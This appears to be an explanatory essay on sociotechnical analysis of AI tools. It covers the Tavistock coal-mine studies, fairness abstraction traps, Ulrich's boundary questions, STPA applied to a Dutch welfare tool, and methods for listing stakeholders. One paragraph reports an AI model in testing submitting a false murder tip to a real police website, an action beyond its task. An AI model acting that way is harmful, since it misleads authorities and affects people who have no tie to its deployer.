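# Sociotechnical analysis of AI deployments: identifying stakeholders, what they want, and the history and culture of the setting

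## What a sociotechnical analysis is and where it comes from

A sociotechnical analysis is a study of a technology together with the people, work routines, rules and institutions that determine what it does in practice. Researchers call this combination a sociotechnical system. The analysis is meant to explain why a tool that passes its tests can fail or do harm once people use it.

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf list the questions that technical analysis answers: whether the code works, whether it runs efficiently and reliably under laboratory conditions, and whether it meets the customer's or regulator's specification. They consider all of these necessary, and add questions about the systems around the technology, the problem it can actually solve, and who holds power over whom where it is used.

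One of their cases involves software without AI. In 2016 the US Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and has them log their activities. Legislators wanted to reduce fraud, and vendors promised to reduce wasted time. But much of an aide's care for a sick or disabled person does not divide into separate tasks, and aides came to feel burdened, watched and in some cases treated as criminals. Some of the apps were also badly built, but even a perfectly built one would have required aides to record their work in units that did not fit it. Testing the code would not have revealed this problem.

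### The coal-mine studies

Sociotechnical analysis is much older than its use in AI policy. It grew out of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations' work in British coal mining just after the Second World War. A group of psychiatrists and social researchers had founded the institute in London in 1946. Trist, one of the two people who began the work, looks back on it in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). The government had recently nationalised the mines. Productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

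Before the machines came, small groups of miners each worked a short stretch of coal and were responsible for the whole job, from extracting the coal to supporting the roof. Conveyors made it possible to work one long continuous face, called a "longwall", and managers split the job across three shifts. Roughly, the first shift undercut the coal and broke it up with explosives. The second shovelled it on to the conveyor and set supports under the newly exposed roof. The third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels so that cutting could start again. Each man now had one task, and each shift depended on how the previous one had left the face.

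Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described the results in 1951 in "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the paper, its main observations were that no team could see the whole task any longer, that the bonds between the men weakened, and that low morale, mutual blame and resistance followed. New layers of management were also added, because nobody could oversee the whole operation from one place. Trist later said that the supervision holding it all together "had become coercive".

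The paper left out what Bamforth had found when he went back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work. Men in one seam, the Haighmoor, had organised themselves into groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high. The men said they had revived habits from before mechanisation and adapted them to the new equipment. The regional board of the nationalised industry refused to let the research continue and resisted any mention of the seam in print, for fear that miners elsewhere would expect the same.

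Retellings of the case tend to leave out who found the remedy. In Chen and Metcalf's version, a mine owner calls in the researchers, who find out what is wrong and help to fix it. According to Trist, a local manager conceived the technical scheme and the miners themselves proposed how to staff it. The researchers noticed the new arrangement and saw that it might apply elsewhere. Anyone who takes the case as a model for work on AI should remember that the people doing the job had found the remedy before the analysts arrived.

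Trist, Higgin and colleagues later took measurements in the Durham coalfield. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. The "conventional" face had 38 men in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay sheet. The "composite" face had 41 men in a single team, who split one pay sheet equally and rotated tasks and shifts by their own scheme.

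| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Shifts lost with no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

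On the conventional face, the cutters earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The fillers earned by the ton and put in roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move them. Nobody protested at inheriting the extra work, because management paid for it. Trist and colleagues call this "made work" and put it at a quarter of all time at the face. Supervisors spent their days bargaining over it, with a price list of 170 items. The composite face had an agreement with only seven items. A man who left a mess there would share its cost and might well be on the shift that had to clear it up. A group that finished early went on to the next task.

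The raw tonnages exaggerate the benefit of composite working, because the composite face also had thicker coal and better haulage. The researchers therefore also estimated what each face could have produced. They acknowledged that they had studied only one face of each kind, and claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. In his 1981 summary, Trist left out the differences in coal and haulage, describing output as 25% higher on a face alike "in every respect" but organisation. Two other reservations seem fair. The composite team had chosen its own members. It also shared both pay and work, with 42% of the men's possible earnings dependent on output, and the comparison cannot show which had more effect.

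Trist and colleagues also compared that composite team with another in the same pit that had identical machinery and the same pay agreement. Both teams had chosen their own members. In one, the men rotated freely between jobs, while in the other they mostly kept to one job and one place. Each month the rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, and it lost 8% of shifts to absence, compared with 10% in the other team. When the seam deteriorated and the work grew heavier, single-day absences stayed level in the rotating team but doubled in the other. These differences are small, but neither pay nor machinery can explain them.

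The National Coal Board received the findings in 1958 and did not dispute them but took no action, and the union's national executive never replied. Trist writes that the Board's priorities were closing uneconomic pits and concluding a national pay agreement with the union, and that it did not want either disrupted.

Historians of mining have since questioned the before-and-after story. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* argues that miners kept control over their own work through new machines and new payment systems, and lost it only when full automation brought surveillance of the coalface. If so, the longwall itself did less damage than Trist and Bamforth supposed. But this would strengthen their more general claim that the same machinery permits more than one way of working, and that the choice between them has consequences.

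### Joint optimisation

Engineers of the period designed the machine first, then the organisation it seemed to require. If the resulting jobs were miserable, the employer could compensate with better pay or kinder managers. Trist instead concluded from the mines that designers can arrange people and equipment, while economic performance and job satisfaction are outcomes that depend on how well those arrangements fit each other. The design rule that follows, joint optimisation, is to design the work and the machine together. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) formulates it as giving the social and the technical equal weight whenever possible.

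Designers first group tasks into "unit operations", stretches of work that belong together, and make a work group responsible for each. They then look for "variances", points where what happens departs from what should happen, and try to let the group that meets a variance deal with it. For example, coal left on the face by the fillers is a variance. On the conventional longwall, a supervisor negotiated a price for removing it, whereas the composite team removed it themselves. The group also takes over maintenance and supplies, while management still coordinates the wider system.

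Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed the experience into nine principles in 1976. Several apply to software almost unchanged. Designers should specify only what is essential, so that workers know what to achieve but decide how to do it themselves. Information should go first to the people who need it to act, whereas a bureaucratic firm would send it to their managers. Design never finishes, because the conditions of the work keep changing.

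Enid Mumford, a British researcher who had studied the introduction of computers since the 1960s, applied the approach to office work. In the 1970s she worked mostly with junior clerical staff in manufacturers, hospitals and banks, helping them reorganise their work around new systems for sales accounts, stock control and invoicing. The future users took part in the design. Mumford valued democracy at work for its own sake, but acknowledged that not all her clients did. Many firms knew little about computers, wanted staff to accept them, and were nervous of the unions. Sociotechnical work on AI dates back to the early 1980s, when the Digital Equipment Corporation, which had experience of the approach, began to introduce expert systems, the rule-based AI of the day, into its factories and sales offices and needed the cooperation of powerful groups of staff.

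Few of the sociotechnical projects lasted. According to Mumford, the approach spread in the 1970s, when industry was expanding and firms feared losing workers, and gave way to downsizing and cost cutting over the next two decades. She adds that it is hard to use where the parties are hostile to one another.

The concept itself is also unclear, because authors divide the social and technical systems differently. For Trist the technical system is the equipment, while Mumford includes the associated work structure. And a designer who tries to optimise both systems with "equal weight" still has no rule for what to do when efficiency and a decent job conflict. That conflict didn't arise in Durham, where both improved together.

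### What Science and Technology Studies added

The Durham researchers compared ways of organising work around the same machines. Researchers in Science and Technology Studies, the academic field that examines how society shapes science and technology and is shaped by them, studied how machines come to take the form they do. The best-known answer is in "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts", a 1984 paper by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Their method starts from "relevant social groups", sets of people who attach the same meaning to an object.

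Their example was the bicycle. Athletic young men of the 1870s liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and dangerous. Many women and older men considered it unsafe, and long skirts made it nearly impossible to ride. Each group had its own problems with the machine and so favoured different solutions. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, and they laughed at the tyre until riders using it started to win races. After that, they saw it as a way to go faster. The bicycle's design settled once the groups had stopped objecting to it, for different reasons. Chen and Metcalf note that some designers also tried to limit the freedom of travel that cycling had suddenly given women.

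Asking whether a system works is therefore incomplete without asking for whom. A benefits agency may judge a fraud-detection model by the money it recovers, while claimants know it as the reason their payment stopped. Both descriptions can be accurate. A weakness of the method, as the political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out, is that it can overlook people who had no voice in the design.

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich studied the same relation from the designer's side. In "The De-Scription of Technical Objects" (1992), she argued that designers imagine a future user with certain skills, motives and surroundings, and build those assumptions into the device. She called the result a script. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit that French engineers had designed for poorer countries. The engineers assumed that users who tampered with the kit would only break it, so they gave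 it non-standard plugs and wires of fixed length. But buyers' rooms varied in size, and the local electricians who might have adapted the kit could not get the parts.

AI tools carry scripts of this kind. Sepsis Watch is a machine-learning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina that helps clinicians identify and treat sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction in 2020. According to Chen and Metcalf's account of the study, the designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians but had not considered that nurses and medical technicians would do most of the work of operating the system and interpreting its output. The tool disrupted workflows and unspoken rules of rank, and it became effective partly because staff did unplanned work to repair the disruption. Measuring the model's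 accuracy would not have revealed these problems or the work staff did to fix them.

### What the word means in AI policy

"Sociotechnical" has since become a common but vague word in AI policy. In 2024, Chen and Metcalf pointed to official documents that leave it undefined, including the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and to others that define it as the interaction between technology and society, which they call accurate but banal. AI companies use the word to describe some of their research. Teams working on responsible AI apply it to both the harms of algorithms and the safeguards against them. Other writers use it mainly to mean the opposite of "techno-solutionism", the belief that social problems have simple technical solutions. A more cynical reading is that some technologists use it to label problems they would like somebody else to handle, which is the reverse of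 the original idea. The hyphenated spelling is more common in management research, while Science and Technology Studies usually drops the hyphen.

The empirical sense of "sociotechnical" is the one worth keeping. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, work routines, rules and institutions that determine what it does in practice. An analysis of the system makes claims about how the whole behaves, and observation can contradict them. The Durham researchers, for example, could have found that their two coal faces performed alike. In this sense the word doesn't imply approval, since it applies to a smoothly running surveillance system as much as to a cooperative. It does rule out studying the model alone and treating the rest as background, a habit behind the five "abstraction traps" that Andrew Selbst and colleagues described in 2019.

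A sociotechnical analysis has to distinguish several groups of people. Users operate the AI tool or read its output directly. Practitioners are people whose professional work the tool enters, such as nurses or caseworkers. Many practitioners are also users, but a physician who acts on a colleague's report of an alert may never see the screen. Affected communities bear the consequences of the output whether or not they use the system, as patients do in a hospital. All of these people are stakeholders, a term for anyone who can affect the system or is affected by it. Stakeholders also include the developers who build the tool and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use in its own setting.

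## Deciding what counts as part of the system

No analysis can cover everything relevant to an AI tool, so the analyst begins by deciding which people, records, rules and machines belong to the system and treats everything else as its surroundings. This boundary determines which failures the analyst can find.

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss hearings if released before trial. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes three boundaries that developers might draw around such a tool. The narrowest, the "algorithmic frame", contains only the model. Developers can ask how well its outputs match the recorded outcomes, but the question of fairness does not arise. The "data frame" adds the model's inputs and outputs, so developers can ask whether the records reflect past discrimination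 and whether the scores treat groups alike. The "sociotechnical frame" also includes the people and institutions that act on the scores, especially the judge.

Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of defendants in each of two groups. Within the data frame, it treats the groups equally. But if judges follow every such recommendation in one group and only half in the other, and detain nobody else, then 30% of the first group and 15% of the second go to jail. The statistics about the model are still correct, but someone who studies only the model won't find this disparity.

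Selbst and colleagues call the underlying mistake an abstraction error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for outside checks on leading AI companies, also uses the term, for testing one component in isolation and then drawing conclusions about the risk posed by the whole system and organisation. Dobbe (2025) similarly argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that designers can build safety into a system but never into a model alone.

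### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues wrote for researchers who were trying to make machine learning fair. They describe five traps, each a different way of overlooking the social setting.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system to which a criterion such as fairness is supposed to apply. For example, the guarantee for the court scores covers the scores, but any injustice lies in who goes to jail. An analyst can catch this by asking which decision the criterion applies to and whether the people who shape that decision are inside the system's boundary. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action. Anyone who guarantees fairness should state which parts of the system the guarantee covers.

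Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, which leads to the portability trap of reusing a tool in a setting where its assumptions fail. Picking out promising job applicants and picking out risky defendants can both be programmed as classification, so a developer can move a method from one to the other with little change. But some fairness methods assume that the data describe people accurately, and others assume that groups do not really differ in the relevant respect. Either assumption might hold for an employer but not a court, or for one court but not another. Analysts can check for this by writing down the uses and surroundings the tool was designed for, much like the "script" that Akrich found in the solar lighting kit, and comparing each assumption with the new context.

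The formalism trap consists in taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social concept. A well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that the score was equally accurate for both. Some simple arithmetic shows how both can be right. Suppose that in each of two groups a tool finds 80% of the people who will reoffend, and that 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. If 50 people out of 100 in one group reoffend, the tool flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Those 10 are 20% of the people who would have stayed out of trouble. If 20 out of 100 reoffend in the other group, it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is only 5% of the law-abiding. In general,

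false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders the tool finds. If p differs between the groups, an imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly cannot equalise v, s and the false positive rate all at once.

When definitions of fairness conflict, mathematics cannot settle which should give way. That depends on the setting, since a false positive in hiring means an extra interview for the employer, while in court it can keep someone locked up. Fairness also depends on procedure, as the same dismissal can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. People also keep arguing about what fairness requires, so analysts should check whether the design leaves room for that argument, for example by giving defence lawyers a model they can understand and a formal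 chance to contest its result before the judge.

A new tool also changes the setting it enters, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. When CT scanners arrived in two otherwise identical hospitals, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing struggle over who could run the machines and interpret the images. In sentencing, a score for dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. A pilot study can show whether judges follow the scores before the tool is fully deployed. Selbst and colleagues also recommend considering "what if" scenarios. For instance, a newly elected local government might take a tool meant to get people out of jail and use it to keep them there.

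Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to see that the best answer may involve no new technology. If a court released everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, it would have much less need for a pretrial score. To avoid this trap, analysts can compare the proposed tool with the existing human process and with policy changes, as well as with other algorithms. Sometimes the law determines whether a tool is used, as in Pennsylvania, which requires a risk assessment for sentencing.

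Selbst and colleagues suggest running the checks in reverse, starting with solutionism. This seems right, because a team that starts from a tool and works outwards may never ask whether to build it. They support the checks with examples and theory, but did not test whether teams that use them build better systems. The checks are also more useful for spotting that a boundary is too narrow than for deciding where it should go.

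### Ulrich's boundary questions

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist and philosopher, devised a more systematic procedure in the 1980s and called it critical systems heuristics. It consists of twelve questions, which Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arrange by four sources of influence. In plain words they are roughly these:

| Source of influence | Whose role? | What is at stake? | What is the difficulty? |
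|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? | Which resources does the decision-maker control? | Which conditions lie beyond that control? |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | What knowledge and skills does the work need? | What serves as assurance of success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | What chance do those people have to express their interests and reject the system's premises? | How can conflicting worldviews be reconciled? |

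Each question has an "is" form and an "ought" form. Suppose a city buys software to speed up decisions on benefits. A manager might say that the measure of success is processing time, but that it ought to be the share of eligible people who get their money. The gap between the two answers shows that the boundary currently excludes wrongly refused applicants. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that beginners start with the beneficiaries, and they find that many people answer the "ought" form more easily.

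Every description of a situation leaves things out, and when someone acts on the description, the omissions serve some people better than others. Ulrich's questions are meant to expose these choices about what to leave out, not to correct them. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) says that no method can determine the right boundary, and that choosing one is a question of legitimacy that should be settled democratically. This is of limited help in a hospital or company where the people affected have no vote.

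The wording of the questions also causes trouble. A reader who had used them in interviews for a master's project told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the questions wordy and inaccessible. Ulrich replied that most people can manage with the short versions once they understand the intent.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers have a different procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of safety work in industries such as aviation and energy. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

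1. List the losses, meaning anything of value that stakeholders are not prepared to lose, such as a life or a mission. Then list the hazards: states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for commands and arrows pointing up for feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be missing when someone needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or of the wrong duration.
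4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a safe command would have no effect.

An aircraft's automatic brakes illustrate the third step. Braking is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off, so analysts have to record the circumstances along with the command. In the fourth step, they look for causes. A controller, human or machine, relies on feedback about the situation. If a sensor fails or nobody passes on a complaint, the controller's information can be wrong, and a decision that is sensible given that information can do harm. Analysts also ask what happens when a command shown as an arrow on the diagram is not obeyed.

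STPA draws the system boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. Engineers at a nuclear power plant can control whether radioactive material escapes but not the wind, so the escape is a hazard of the system and the wind is part of its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas also advise listing only about seven to ten hazards, since a longer list makes it harder to notice what is missing.

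### Avola, a welfare tool in a Dutch city

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied STPA to Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law, unlike Amsterdam's Smart Check, a welfare-screening model that learned from past cases. The caseworker makes the final decision.

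The city, which the researchers do not name, describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. At the time, the register covered 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The Avola entry lists the system's data sources and legal basis, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also records that the city has assessed the system's effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

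Eight people took part in the study: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two advisers from civil society organisations. Six of them attended one of two three-hour mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of the system, based mainly on the register, and marked what was missing or unclear. The study's researchers merged the six maps into one control structure and carried out the rest of the analysis themselves.

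They named three losses: wrongful denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. In their four scenarios, an error starts at the caseworker's desk and its effects spread from there.

In the first, a citizen's record is out of date, a possibility that one of the ombudsman's researchers raised, and Avola wrongly finds the person ineligible. The caseworker thinks the tool simply applies the law and approves the result. That approval is the unsafe control action, and the denied benefit is the loss. One civil society adviser pointed out that the register stresses caseworkers' discretion but doesn't describe the conditions in which they exercise it. They might be short of time, or have to justify each departure from Avola's recommendation to quality-control staff.

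In the second scenario, the citizen complains, and the department may treat the complaint as a single case. Unless someone adds up the complaints, nobody sees a pattern, the city requests no change, and the software company never corrects the rule. In the third, the citizen turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the law was translated into software. The fundamental rights assessment mentions "legal tests" but does not describe them. In the last, a civil society organisation considers going to court but lacks evidence. The register records only that the assessments took place. When the city let the researchers read the one on fundamental rights, the answer about error metrics described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

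de Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. Their account of what it leaves out supports this. But it is harder to tell how much the workshops contributed, because some of the most telling evidence came from the internal assessment, and the tendency to over-trust automated advice was already well known from other research. The scenarios are also hypothetical. The study did not document a single wrongful denial.

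The choice of participants limits it further. The researchers were mainly interested in the register, so they left out Avola's developers. They chose ombudsman staff and civil society organisations as intermediaries for citizens, so no welfare applicants took part. Judging by the participants' listed roles, no caseworkers took part either, although the first scenario depends on how caseworkers behave. The ombudsman's researchers added least to the maps and doubted that mapping suited their work. One of them observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

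Elsewhere in the Netherlands, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the city's algorithm register was meant to inform, and other reviewers have found registers either too short on detail to be useful or too technical for citizens. Registers may be more useful inside the organisation, because staff must take stock of their algorithms and the risks to fill one in.

### What each procedure misses

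Unlike Ulrich's questions, STPA can trace a path from an outdated record to an unpaid benefit in steps that can each be checked. But an STPA analysis covers only the losses somebody has listed, and Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to draw up that list. A city could follow every step correctly and still list "slow processing" as the only loss. Asking Ulrich's questions about who benefits and who speaks for the people affected would expose the omission. In the Avola study, it would also have raised the question of whether intermediaries should stand in for applicants.

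In STPA, the system's boundary is the limit of what its designers can control, whereas Ulrich asks who set that limit and whether it should be there. If a city treats caseworker staffing as beyond its control, time pressure becomes, like the wind at the power plant, something to plan around rather than change. But the city decides how many caseworkers to employ. So it makes sense to start with Ulrich's questions, use the answers to define the losses and the boundary, and then trace the failures with STPA.

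Both procedures still depend on the analyst's imagination, and a list of common weaknesses can help. One such scheme groups 24 weaknesses, collected from research on machine learning and system safety, into eight dimensions:

- misspecification, where the design leaves out part of the setting;
- bias and error in the model's output;
- interpretation, where people misread the output or trust it too much;
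- performative behaviour, where predictions change what people do;
- adaptation, where users work around the tool or find new purposes for it;
- dynamic change in data, rules or the wider world;
- downstream impact on other processes that use the output;
- accountability, where nobody clearly answers for the result.

Interviews in late 2021 and early 2022 with 18 people in and around two Dutch banks gave the scheme some support. One bank had built a model to sort the alerts from an older system for detecting money laundering. The bank's analysts joined the project only when the model was ready for testing. They could not understand the technical descriptions of the model's inputs and had to write their own translation. The bank wanted fewer false positives to save the analysts' time, but nobody there mentioned that each false positive also meant a customer was under investigation. Bank staff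 also had little to say about performative behaviour, which a representative of the Dutch central bank considered very relevant. Two banks are a small sample, and the interviews predate the spread of generative AI.

### When to stop widening the boundary

An analysis has to finish while its results can still affect the decision, so it cannot trace every dependency. Caseworkers depend on managers, managers on budgets, and budgets on elections, and the chain may never end. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social contingency. They note that a mobile phone depends on satellites, regulators and standards bodies, and that a hurricane can cut off its power. Ulrich would add that a complete picture is impossible.

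A usable stopping rule can be built from a test in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), which asks whether the sources of risk, the harms, the evidence, the means of correction and the governing authority all lie inside the boundary. Applied to one loss at a time, it tells the analyst to widen the boundary until it contains:

- whatever causes the loss;
- the people who suffer it;
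- the evidence that would reveal it;
- a means of correcting it;
- someone with the authority to use that means.

After that, the analyst includes something only if it could change the decision to build, alter or drop the tool. The analyst records what they leave out and why, so that others can object.

In the Avola case, an outdated record and the caseworker's misplaced trust cause the wrongful denial, and the applicant suffers the loss. Complaints would provide the evidence if somebody added them up. The fault can be corrected through a request to the software company, and the aldermen, the city politicians who commissioned Avola and approve or reject such systems, have the authority. For this loss, the analyst can stop at the aldermen, although the study's map continued up through the city council and the interior ministry to the national parliament. But if the law itself excluded people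 who ought to receive benefits, software that applied it perfectly would exclude them too. The boundary would then have to include the legislators, because nobody in the city could correct the fault.

The rule depends on the list of losses, which may omit losses to people nobody has thought of. The first boundary therefore has to stay provisional until the analyst has found out who those people are.

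## Listing the users, practitioners and affected communities

A team that lists stakeholders from memory tends to name the people it already deals with: the managers who commissioned the tool, the staff who will operate it and the company that sells it. A more systematic search takes six steps.

1. Follow the workflow. List everyone who gives the tool information, operates it, reads its output or acts on what somebody else has read.
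2. Look at the data. Add the people whom the records describe, including those who appear only in somebody else's record.
3. Look for hidden work. Add the people who label training data, correct the output or deal with complaints about it.
4. Ask who cannot use the tool, and who will not.
5. Ask whom the tool could harm even though they have no tie to the deployer.
6. Ask each of these people whom else to ask. Stop when new names bring no new concerns.

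An analyst can find most users and practitioners by tracing the workflow, including what people do with the output after it appears on screen. Tracing the data identifies people who may not know that the tool exists. For AI systems that imitate people, for example, *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the "target", whose identity or behaviour the system simulates, from those who interact with the simulation, watch it or run it. The target may be a whole social group or someone who has died.

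Hidden work often takes place at another company or in another country. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for an OpenAI safety filter. A hospital or city that buys an AI tool would not find such workers by studying its own staff.

People stay away from a technology for different reasons. Sally Wyatt, a researcher in Science and Technology Studies, divided non-users of the internet into people who never wanted it, people who chose to stop using it, people who never had access, and people who lost access. A deployer that knows only that uptake is low may offer training, which won't help someone who objects on principle.

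People with no tie to the deployer are the hardest stakeholders to identify. In July 2026, Anthropic had set its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. A stakeholder list based on Anthropic's own testing process would hardly have included Philadelphia detectives or a murder victim's family.

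The stopping rule in the sixth step is based on concerns rather than names because there is always another person to name. If the seventh receptionist raises only concerns that the first six raised, the analyst can move on. But people mostly recommend others they know, so a search that starts with doctors may stop turning up new concerns before it reaches any patients. It is safer to start from several people who don't know one another.

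### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Since the 1990s, the researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed Value Sensitive Design, a method for taking account of human values in the design of technology. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the technology without interacting with it. One person can have both roles. For example, a doctor who uses a hospital's software may later be a patient there.

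Friedman and colleagues showed why the distinction matters in "The Watcher and the Watched" (2006). A camera filmed a public plaza, and a large screen in an office overlooking it showed the picture live. The office workers were the direct stakeholders and the people crossing the plaza were the indirect ones. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and, in a second study, interviewed 120 people from the two groups. Most participants thought people should have some privacy even in a public place. More women than men were concerned about the installation, and women were equally concerned whether they were watching or being watched. Men's concern differed between the two roles, so interviewing only the office workers would have given a skewed picture.

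Many lists of requirements cover only direct stakeholders, so separating direct from indirect stakeholders is a useful check. But the indirect group is very broad. It includes both a patient whose file contains an error and a stranger mentioned in passing in that file, and the analyst has to look for them in different places.

### An illustration: software that writes up consultations

Suppose a medical practice buys a tool that records consultations, transcribes them and drafts a summary for the patient's file. The following list is illustrative and does not come from a study.

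| Group | Role | Stake | What they know that others do not | How a list would miss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Users who check and sign the summary | Less typing, but liability for errors | Which summaries they sign without reading closely | It would include them, but perhaps not temporary staff |
| Nurses and pharmacists | Practitioners who act on the summary | They may give a wrong dose because of it | Which omissions cause trouble a week later | They never open the tool |
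| Medical secretaries | Hidden workers who used to type the letters and now correct the drafts | Their jobs, and credit for the corrections | Which errors doctors overlook | The budget shows them only as a saving |
| Labellers at the supplier's subcontractor | Hidden workers who correct sample transcripts | Pay, and exposure to distressing material | How much of a consultation outsiders hear | The practice has no contract with them |
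| Patients in general | Affected community | Correct treatment and privacy | What they kept to themselves because of the recording | The team assumes that doctors speak for them |
| Patients with impaired speech | Affected community | A file that matches what they said | Which of their words come out wrong | Average accuracy figures hide them |
| Patients who refuse to be recorded | Non-users | Equal care without having to justify themselves | Why they refuse, and how staff react | The tool holds no data about them |
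| Relatives whom patients talk about | Affected, with no tie to the practice | Claims about their drinking or violence in a file they cannot see | Whether the claims are true | They do not know about the recording |

Nurses and pharmacists are direct stakeholders here because they read the output, even though they never use the software. Patients take up three rows because their interests differ. A patient who is glad to have the doctor's full attention cannot represent one who stopped mentioning a drug habit once the recording began.

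*Careless Whisper* (2024) provides evidence for the row on impaired speech. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. These were more common when speakers paused a lot, which is common in people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. An analyst who knew only the overall error rate would have no reason to invite such speakers.

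### People whom nobody names

Wiebe Bijker also recommends asking each person whom else to ask, which he calls rolling a snowball, to find the "relevant social groups" in a technology's history. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, compare his two accounts of the bicycle. His essay with Trevor Pinch explains the bicycle's development mainly through two groups of potential riders. His 1995 book gives more prominence to manufacturers and also discusses Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Klein and Kleinman ask whether a wider search is necessarily better. They are more worried that the method can miss a group altogether without anyone noticing, which also hides the reason for the group's absence.

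Their survey of earlier research describes how people in the countryside began to adapt cars. Men had the role of technical expert and turned cars into mobile sources of power, while women only operated the new machines. A researcher who started with the men rebuilding the cars might never have been referred to a woman.

In a 1991 lecture, published in 1993 as "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", Winner objected that a study of relevant social groups can overlook people who had no voice in a design but must live with it. He asked who decides which groups are relevant. Researchers who study only the groups that negotiated over a design will also miss the choices that never came up for negotiation. Winner thought the whole approach, known as social constructivism, lacked any standpoint from which to criticise these exclusions.

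Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replies that Winner has mistaken a research method for a political position. Researchers can decline to explain a machine's success by its efficiency without considering all machines equally acceptable. Aibar adds that concepts such as the script, which Akrich applied to the solar lighting kit, have helped reveal decisions that never reached the agenda. If people without technical training have shaped technologies, nothing in principle prevents weaker groups from doing so too. Aibar thinks these groups usually know their own interests quite well but lack practical tools and resources. But Aibar concedes that researchers in the field paid too little explicit attention to political questions, and fully agrees with Winner that this could leave their work irrelevant outside universities.

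This reply is a better defence of the theory than of snowball sampling. A script can reveal a missing group, as when a form that requires a fixed address shows that its designers had not thought of homeless people. But the analyst has to look for the script, and interviews with the people already on the list may never lead the analyst to it. Bijker answers that researchers should use their judgement about which groups to include. Klein and Kleinman consider the problem too serious to leave to judgement, and propose starting from categories that have proved useful in earlier studies. If a category is empty, the analyst can ask why.

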